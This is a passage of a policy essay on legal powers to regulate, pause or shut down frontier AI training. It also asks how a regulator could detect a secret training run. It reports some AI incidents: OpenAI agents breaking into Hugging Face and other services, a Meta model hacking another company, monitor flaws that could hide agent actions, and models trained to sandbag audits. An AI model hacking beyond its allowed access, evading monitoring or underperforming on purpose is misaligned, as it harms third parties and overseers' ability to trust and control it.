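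To stop a training run, a president would need Title I of the Act, which lets presidents put government orders first and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. LawAI describes two ways of turning this into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or it could order developers that didn't meet them to do different work first. Either might delay the imaginary company's run. But presidents have normally used Title I to get things made, such as masks and ventilators during the pandemic. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the allocation power has barely been used since the Korean War and is largely untested.

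In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Act for nearly the opposite purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the government could plausibly argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. It would have a weaker case if it demanded that Anthropic retrain a model to remove its safeguards, because that looks more like a new product.

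Section 708 of the Act could help companies that want to slow down together. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies, which then have a defence against antitrust lawsuits over actions they take to carry out the agreements. LawAI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to set a pace for larger training runs. This might ease the competition-law worries about the White House Accord, but section 708 could not compel any company to join.

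### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

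The department did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that Act, officials can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular export, effective immediately and without public consultation. The rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the usual court review of agency action, so companies have little recourse, though they can still argue that an order is unconstitutional.

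Export controls fit model weights well, since these can be copied and sent abroad, but they fit remote use less well, because a customer in Paris who queries the model never receives the weights. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use counts as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to cover foreign remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that its members shared this doubt. The question was still open when the department restored access to Anthropic's models.

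None of this plainly covers a domestic training run. If the imaginary company trained its model in Texas, employed only Americans and kept the weights there, it would export nothing. Officials could disrupt a real laboratory by barring its foreign engineers from the work, but its American staff could continue. Rozenshtein also warns that such an order might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safety problem.

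The rules do restrict some things that Americans do without exporting anything. For example, Americans need a licence to support the development of biological weapons. LawAI thinks the government could in theory extend such controls to the creation of AI models. But officials would have to connect the training run to a prohibited use. A general fear that the model might escape human control would probably not be enough.

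### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or its nationals. The emergency must concern a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. LawAI suggests that a president could use the Act to make American developers pass safety tests before selling access to their models overseas. That use is uncertain because the Act exempts "information" and "informational materials", and courts have not decided whether these include model weights.

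A president who wanted to stop the imaginary company's run could point to its foreign shareholders or imported chips. But the danger would come mainly from an American laboratory, so the Act would be a poor fit.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to letting the government shut AI systems down. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids over more than five miles. The government could argue that these include the computers in a data centre. LawAI says no president has ever used the power and doubts that courts would apply it to AI.

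The government also has slower and more limited options. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair practices that are likely to injure consumers, and some of its settlements have required companies to delete models built from illegally collected data. The president can attach safety conditions to federal contracts, but a developer could avoid them by giving up government work.

### How courts would treat a stretched reading

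Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. If the Commerce Department claimed that the power to "allocate facilities" let it idle a data centre, a judge would not have to defer to that interpretation.

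The major questions doctrine is another obstacle, and the Supreme Court could well use it to reject an order halting frontier training. When the executive claims a power of vast economic and political importance, especially a new one, the Court looks for clear authorisation from Congress. It formally adopted the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The Cato Institute lists student loan forgiveness, emissions rules and vaccine mandates among the Biden policies that the Court rejected on these grounds.

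The Court applied similar scepticism to emergency powers on 20 February 2026. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, it ruled six to three that the president's power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include imposing tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, as Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs* (2026) reports. But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and the three liberal justices in the majority reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

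Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. In *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the law firm Venable expects the decision to influence how lower courts treat claims of executive power. Ronald Levin, a law professor, thinks the major questions doctrine now looks weaker, and argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the majority would have reached the same result without it. On either view, the vote is discouraging for a president trying to stop a domestic training run, because six justices refused to find an enormous power in a vague phrase. An order about foreign access would have a better chance, since the three dissenters stressed the president's broad authority in foreign affairs.

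A legally weak order can still work for a while. Trump imposed the first tariffs about a year before the Court struck them down, and the government collected more than $200 billion in the meantime. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. So a president could probably delay a training run by threatening a company, but he could not rely on existing law for a lasting ban.

### What Congress could enact

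Congress can regulate commerce between the states, and the courts read this power broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the national market. A frontier developer buys chips and electricity on a huge scale and usually hopes to sell the result nationwide. Congress could almost certainly regulate or ban the developer's training runs, even for a model kept in-house.

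Congress may also leave the details to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court confirmed this lenient test in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, when it upheld a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company helped calculate the charges that pay for the fund, but the Court accepted this because a federal agency made the final decision. Private assessors, or the industry-funded body that Hassabis prefers, would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if a government agency could overrule them.

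Delegation is legally riskier when breaking the agency's rules is a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily add new drugs to the list of banned substances. An AI department that updated a compute threshold could rely on this precedent. But the Court did not decide whether Congress must give more specific guidance for criminal rules than for others.

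A criminal law must also be clear enough to give people fair notice and prevent arbitrary prosecutions. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine how dangerous the typical version of a crime would be. It had fewer doubts about laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did. A ban on AI that "exceeds" people across most domains could face a serious vagueness challenge, unlike a ban on unlicensed training above 10^26 operations. Congress could reduce the risk of such a challenge by punishing only developers who knew they were exceeding the legal limit.

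The US Constitution's guarantee of due process normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes away its licence or property, but there is an exception for emergencies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials close a dangerous mine immediately, as long as the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Congress could write an AI shutdown power in the same way.

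The government must pay compensation when it takes private property, but a law against a harmful activity usually does not count as a taking. In 1887 the Supreme Court upheld Kansas's ban on alcohol even though it destroyed most of the value of a brewery. Orders to destroy weights or hand them over are more open to takings claims. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court recognised trade secrets as property and held that the government might owe compensation if it revealed them after promising to keep them secret. But it also held that the government could require companies to submit safety data as a condition of selling pesticides. Hawley's bill, which would make developers hand over weights on request, would therefore be easier to defend if officials had to keep the weights secret. A company that won a takings case would normally get money, and the law would stay in force. But given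 how much developers have invested, the compensation could be enormous.

### Whether training and weights are speech

The First Amendment is the least predictable constraint on Congress. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which forbid speech before it happens. If publishing a model's weights is speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them could be a prior restraint.

The main precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s, American export rules required a licence to post many encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written one as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled two to one that his source code expressed ideas to other programmers and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed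 the rules before the rehearing. The ruling is therefore not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a narrower victory. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that the government may have more room to regulate code because code also makes computers do things. The court did not strike down any rules and sent the case back for a judge to consider the new ones.

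People who think weights are speech can argue that researchers publish them to share knowledge, much as Bernstein did. A developer's decisions about how a model should answer also resemble an editor's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised some of the choices social media companies make with algorithms as protected expression. On this view, a law restricting a model because of what it might tell people would be censorship.

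The opposing argument is that weights tell a computer what to do and that people cannot read them. LawAI thinks this makes them easier to regulate than source code. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. Several justices in *Moody* questioned how far protection for algorithms should extend. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled.

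Training is harder to defend as speech than publication, because a training run is computation that communicates nothing to anyone. A developer can reply that the government may not ban printing presses in order to stop newspapers. That argument would be strong against a law that forbade training models to express certain opinions, but much weaker against a compute threshold or a security rule, which applies regardless of the model's output. Courts usually uphold such neutral rules if they serve an important interest and do not restrict much more speech than necessary.

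If a court did treat weights as speech, the government would probably cite a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, an American magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article under the Atomic Energy Act. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would limit free speech for a time, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make a similar argument about irreversible harm.

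But the case is a weak precedent. The government dropped it after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it, and the magazine then printed the article. The judge could also rely on a statute that specifically restricted nuclear secrets. Congress would be in a stronger position if it defined the dangerous weights precisely and gave developers a quick route to court.

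Even disclosure duties can raise free speech problems. Governments can usually require companies to state plain facts about their products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report their policies on subjects such as hate speech and disinformation, because those parts forced the companies to speak about controversial matters. An AI developer could make a similar objection to publishing its opinion of catastrophic risk, but would have a weaker objection to telling an agency in confidence that a model had escaped.

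In the United States, requirements to report facts to the government are the least vulnerable to legal challenge, followed by audits and security rules. Training licences are riskier but defensible if the statute sets clear criteria and allows appeals. A ban on publishing weights or research, or a criminal ban that relied on a loose definition of superintelligence, would be the most vulnerable.

### What states may do

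States do not need a grant of power from the Constitution to regulate AI, but Congress can override, or preempt, their laws. Congress can do this explicitly, or courts can infer preemption when a state law conflicts with a federal one or when Congress has taken over regulation of a whole field. Federal agencies can also preempt state law, but only with authority from Congress.

Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The funding condition could also be challenged, since Congress generally holds the power to set conditions on grants. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy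 statement claiming that federal law already overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, denies that the commission has this authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The fight over Colorado's AI Act could have tested these claims. The 2024 law dealt with discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case (Pillsbury 2026). On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the public. The administration's opponents say the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have pressured the state, but they did not resolve the preemption question.

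Congress has considered several ways to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have created federal disclosure rules, audits by licensed organisations and protection for whistleblowers. The auditors would have assessed whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is a much looser test than proof of safety.

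The draft's preemption clause met strong opposition, including a letter signed by 203 state lawmakers. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" at a panel on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states.

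The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, has a narrower clause. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Read literally, the clause might block another law like California's SB 53 but leave states free to require licences. Trahan's rewrite, which she outlined on 19 November, would turn the clause into a minimum standard that state laws could exceed. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

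As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI rules, so states could legislate on frontier models, subject to the First Amendment and other constitutional limits. One of those limits bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or placing excessive burdens on interstate trade. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork from other states, so developers could not defeat a state AI law just by showing that it affected them nationwide.

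### Britain and the European Union

The British Parliament faces none of these constitutional obstacles, because it can pass a law on any subject and no court can strike the law down. If Parliament enacted ControlAI's draft bill, a developer could argue that the ban violated its rights to free expression or property under the European Convention on Human Rights. A court could declare the Act incompatible with the convention, but the Act would stay in force until Parliament or ministers changed it. The developer could then take its case to the European Court of Human Rights.

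British ministers have much less freedom than Parliament. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make regulations in a serious emergency, which might include ordering a data centre to shut down. Parliament must approve the regulations within a week, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. The regulations can't create crimes with a prison sentence of more than three months. Ministers would need a new statute to impose a lasting licensing system or ban.

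The European Union can legislate only where its member states have given it power by treaty. It based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. This power can support a ban. The EU's highest court upheld a ban on selling a type of oral tobacco in 2004, but in 2000 it had annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did too little to help the market work.

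The EU could almost certainly forbid companies to sell a superintelligence in Europe. It would find it harder to justify a ban on building one that never left the laboratory. Its lawyers could argue that conflicting national bans would distort competition between European developers, but a court might see this as a pretext for a safety law.

The treaties also leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU could ban a private project in France and still be unable to stop the French military from running a similar one.

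In the table below, "settled" means that existing law points clearly one way, and "contested" means that a serious legal challenge could succeed.

| Duty | US president under existing law | Congress | US states, without preemption | UK Parliament | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report training runs and incidents | Contested; Biden used the Defense Production Act | Settled for factual reports | Settled for factual reports | Settled | Settled for models meant for the market |
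| Undergo independent audits | Mostly settled as a contract condition; no general power | Mostly settled | Mostly settled | Settled | Settled for models meant for the market |
| Get approval before training | Contested; no clear power | Commerce power settled; speech claims contested | Contested | Settled | Contested for in-house models |
| Never build a superintelligence | Settled; no power to create this crime | Commerce power settled; vague definitions contested | Contested | Settled | Contested before sale; no power over national security projects |
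| Keep weights unpublished | Contested; export rules generally exempt published software | Contested as a limit on speech | Contested as a limit on speech | Settled | Mostly settled for models placed on the market |
| Shut down in an emergency | Contested; section 606(c) is untested | Mostly settled if a prompt hearing follows | Mostly settled within the state | Settled | Withdrawal from the market settled; laboratory shutdown contested |
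| Cut off foreign users | Contested for remote use; clearer for weights | Mostly settled | Contested; foreign trade is mainly a federal matter | Settled | Mostly settled through trade powers |

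## Whether a regulator could detect and stop a violation

Suppose Congress uses its commerce power to forbid anyone to start a training run above 10^26 operations without approval. The imaginary company starts its run of 5 × 10^26 operations anyway, on chips it owns in Texas, and tells nobody. Officials would have to find out, prove what the company was doing, stop it and punish it. They would have little time, because a 90-day run at a steady rate would pass 10^26 operations on day 18.

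### What the run looks like from outside

Finishing a run that size in 90 days would take about 160,000 chips, if each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the company uses 40% of that capacity. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 225 megawatts, about as much as 190,000 average American homes. The company could not hide a building that uses this much power from the local electricity supplier.

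Officials could easily learn that a data centre exists. Sanders's data centre moratorium bill in the U.S. Senate would have the Energy Department publish a detailed report on each AI data centre every quarter, and give it inspection and subpoena powers to check the figures. But figures for chips and electricity do not show what the chips are computing. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Quarterly reports are also slow, since a 90-day run that began just after one report could be nearly over by the next.

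If the company rented its chips, the cloud provider would know who was paying, how many chips they used and for how long. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained large models. ControlAI's British draft would make major suppliers keep records on domestic customers too. Such checks work best against newcomers, who seldom own a data centre. They would miss the imaginary company, which doesn't rent its chips. A customer could also lie about its purpose or split the work among several providers. Regulators could catch some of the splitting if every provider reported to one office that added up the computing used by connected companies.

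Proposed US laws to track chips would mainly help against smuggling. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a Senate bill, would require a licence to export, re-export or transfer certain chips, which would create a record of who received them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would add location checks to exported chips. In Texas, these measures would only confirm that the company owned 160,000 chips, which it would probably admit anyway. A register of domestic sales could still help officials find an undeclared data centre, because they could look for chips that were sold but aren't at any declared site.

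### What insiders could reveal

Someone has to see the company's records to learn what its chips are doing. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors enough internal access to check how a company divides its computing power. Suppose the imaginary company has a million chips and must use at least 70% of them for customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves 50,000 chips for making models more capable, but the secret run needs 160,000. The company would have to hide the work of the other 110,000 by faking customers and their payments, or by faking safety research that it would then have to publish. Auditors who compared the chips' activity logs with the accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

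Auditors would have to visit often. Illinois will require an audit only once a year, so a developer could complete an entire training run between two audits. Auditors also need the right instructions. Khan points out that the yearly audit in OpenAI's proposed framework would test whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether its public reports are complete. She suggests that companies file confidential, unredacted versions of those reports with a regulator.

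A company might also train its model to do badly on the auditors' tests, so that the model seems less capable than it is. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out the hidden ability, and by using AI tools to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform. The search would be less reliable if the company could choose which records to hand over.

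Whistleblowers can explain what a run is for, which is often unclear from logs. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviewing and protecting them might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing power, if penalties for cheating are harsh. Many employees seem willing to speak up. More than 1,000 people at frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development.

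But signing a letter with 1,000 colleagues is much safer than reporting an employer for a crime. The people who know most may also own company shares worth millions. Congress could offset these deterrents with rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. At those rates, a tip that led to a $1.95 billion fine would earn at least $195 million. Rewards will help less if AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about a secret training run.

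### The first embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could notice a run in progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried using them since the summer of 2026, on quite different terms.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not meet.

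Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up any right to block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can disclose what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed.

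Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators would see more and could publish without permission. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

In OpenAI's initial pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each had one researcher inside the company. Staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed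 every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Two people found all this in three weeks, which is a strong argument for giving outsiders access. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted.

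On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for a larger trial. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Six people from Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

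Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September.

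METR's team at Anthropic might discover a secret run because it can use internal tools and talk to staff much as colleagues do. At OpenAI, METR is examining one run that both sides agreed on. Under an arrangement like that, a company could keep a run secret by agreeing to let evaluators study a different one.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that even the Anthropic team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about subtle violations, such as letting AI choose its own research aims, but a computing job that occupies 160,000 chips would be much harder to miss.

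Evaluators' access is also voluntary, so a company planning a violation could end it first, although ending it suddenly would make a regulator suspicious. Evaluators who waited to publish their findings in a report might reveal a violation only after the 90-day run had finished. A statute would need to guarantee their access and require them to report suspected violations to the authorities immediately.

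### How fast OpenAI noticed its own agents

The attack on Hugging Face is the best available evidence of how quickly developers learn what their systems are doing. OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That was nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure. Sanders's office puts the delay at nearly two weeks, perhaps because it counts from an earlier event.

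Officials and the public learned later still. OpenAI told the European Commission before it disclosed the incident in late July. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the system had accessed four other publicly available services. METR published its independent investigation on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. A regulator that relied on the first report would not have known the full extent of the damage.

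In nine days, the imaginary company would complete a tenth of its run, or 5 × 10^25 operations. A regulator might take much longer than that to learn of the run, because Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, whereas a training run that stays inside its data centre has no victim to report it. The company's executives would know about the run from the first day but would have good reason to keep quiet.

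Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the incident as a reason to place evaluators inside companies, since it arose well before there was a finished model to test. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Meta was also surprised, like OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that Meta acknowledged a similar incident, in which a misconfigured test gave a model internet access and the model hacked another company.

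### Proving what the company did

Suppose an engineer reports the secret run on day 30. Officials would need evidence that a court would accept. They could show that the run was too large with records of how many chips it used, for how long and at what speed. Electricity bills and purchase orders would provide a rough check. The company might reply that it was doing five separate runs of 10^26 operations, none above the limit. The statute would therefore need a rule for adding together runs that contribute to the same model.

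Hawley's S. 2938 would require developers to hand over their code, training data, model weights and architecture, according to LegisTrack. That would give officials much of the evidence they need to detect a violation. But a company with a damaging secret might refuse if it thought the daily fine, set out in the bill's text on congress.wiki, was worth paying.

A developer could also delete its records. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is already a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. But a developer that never kept logs would have none to destroy, so a statute regulating AI developers would have to require them to keep logs.

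Prosecutors would then need evidence of what the executives knew. Emails and testimony from engineers could show that the executives had planned the run and tried to conceal it. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the proposal would also punish attempts to "violate or circumvent" the ban and the pause, which could cover a company that split its run among several subsidiaries. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a court can usually order a company to stop on weaker evidence. Officials could therefore halt the run before they had a criminal case ready.

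### Stopping the run

The fastest judicial remedy is a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can issue one within hours, without hearing from the company if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. To keep the training run on hold after that, the government would need a preliminary injunction, and the company would get a hearing first. Executives who ignored either order could be fined or jailed for contempt.

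But a court needs a law to enforce, and no federal law currently forbids the run. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation of the AI industry, can seek injunctions against unfair business practices, but it would struggle to show that a private training run is one.

| Measure | Under current US law | Under the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A court, if the company is breaking an existing law | A court, if Congress makes the run illegal and authorises the lawsuit |
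| Order to halt or disconnect | The Commerce Department for exports; the president's broader emergency powers are untested | The Department of AI in the Sanders and Casar bill; a Commerce Department official in the FRONTIER Act |
| Licence withdrawal | The Commerce Department for export licences; nobody for training | The Department of AI, which would issue charters to developers |
| Seizure | Investigators with a warrant, if they have evidence of an existing crime | The government, through forfeiture of assets linked to a violation |

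Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Disconnection would make it harder for a model to attack other computers, but it would not stop a training run, because the chips communicate over the data centre's own network.

To stop a training run, someone has to end the job on every chip. The company would still have checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights saved in case something breaks. It could load the latest one at another site and continue training. An effective order would have to cover all the copies, and officials would need to seal one as evidence before destroying the rest. If the staff refused to cooperate, cutting the power would stop the chips at once, but it would also cut off any other customers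 of the data centre.

Stan reports that, after the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Withdrawing the charter would end most of a frontier developer's business and cut off a service that hospitals and government offices might depend on, so officials would probably hesitate to do it. A power to suspend only the right to train new models would be easier to use.

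Seizing and removing 160,000 chips could take weeks, and many might belong to lenders or landlords, so officials would do better to take control of the building that houses them. Model weights are much easier to carry away, but also to copy, so the government could never be certain that it had every copy.

European authorities are not much better able to stop a violation. The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn does not let it switch off a training run, and British ministers would have to rely on temporary emergency regulations.

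### What the penalties would cost

The sanctions differ enormously in size. The table compares them with Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was $65 billion by the end of July.

| Law or bill | Penalty | Compared with $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | About 8 to 24 minutes |
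| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | $365 million a year, or about 0.56% |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1.95 billion, or about 11 days |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution and forfeiture | Potentially the whole company |

The state penalties are for breaking disclosure and safety-plan rules, so they would not apply to the secret run itself. The EU's limit is also lower than it looks for a fast-growing company, because the Commission calculates it from the previous financial year's turnover. If the company's turnover that year had been only $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

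A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected fine exceeds the expected gain. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of $1.95 billion has an expected cost of $975 million, or about five and a half days of revenue. Under S. 2938, the minimum fine for a 90-day violation would be $90 million, which at the same odds has an expected cost of $45 million, or six hours of revenue. A court could impose more, but the company could not be sure it would.

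If the secret run would bring in an extra $10 billion in profit and the chance of detection were 50%, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, almost a third of yearly revenue. At a 90% chance, just over $11 billion would be enough. Better inspection can therefore greatly reduce the fine needed. So can forfeiture, because a company that loses the model also loses the profit it hoped to make.

Executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine. Tom's Guide reports that the 20-year maximum sentence in the Sanders and Casar bill would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people unaffiliated with a company who recklessly violate the law. If ordinary engineers are safe from prosecution, they have less reason to help conceal a violation. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, so even a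 20-year sentence may do little to deter executives who expect to escape detection.

Dissolution is the most severe sanction for a company and perhaps the hardest to use. MeriTalk describes the "corporate death penalty" as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Prosecutors have been wary of destroying large companies since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its indictment over the Enron scandal. Thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs, and in 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the firm's conviction. A frontier developer might expect the government to accept a lesser penalty, especially if the armed forces used its models. A large fine combined with forfeiture of the model would be a more believable threat.

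### Whether the agencies have enough people

These penalties matter little if nobody is looking for violations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, has not had much money to look for them. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in the 2024 budget year, which is what a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue takes in every 80 minutes or so. The centre's staff has also been small, probably a few dozen people.

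Britain's AI Security Institute has annual funding of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, but it depends on developers' cooperation. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, and the Commission initially planned to spend about €46.5 million on setting it up. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them supervise frontier models, because many work on research funding and other parts of AI policy.

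Placing six inspectors at each of the five or so frontier developers would take 30 people, perhaps most of the American centre's staff. Krell says six are too few. Placing 20 at each company would take 100 people, about as many as the British institute's technical staff. Congress could easily afford this. Finding enough people would be harder, because they would need technical skill and security clearances, and AI companies would offer many of them far higher pay. Khan points out that agencies do not yet have a workable way to share classified information with the people who evaluate models.

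Even with funding, a working system takes time to build. Khan notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would start before the new department had any inspectors, so existing agencies would presumably have to police it in the meantime.

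The Trump administration has been arguing against any new regulators. Forkast reported that in early September all the G20 members endorsed principles advising countries not to create regulatory bodies specifically for AI, and that two administration officials co-hosted the meeting where the principles were presented. The principles do not bind Congress, but they suggest that a new department would struggle for staff and money while Trump remained president.

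### Why detection will get harder

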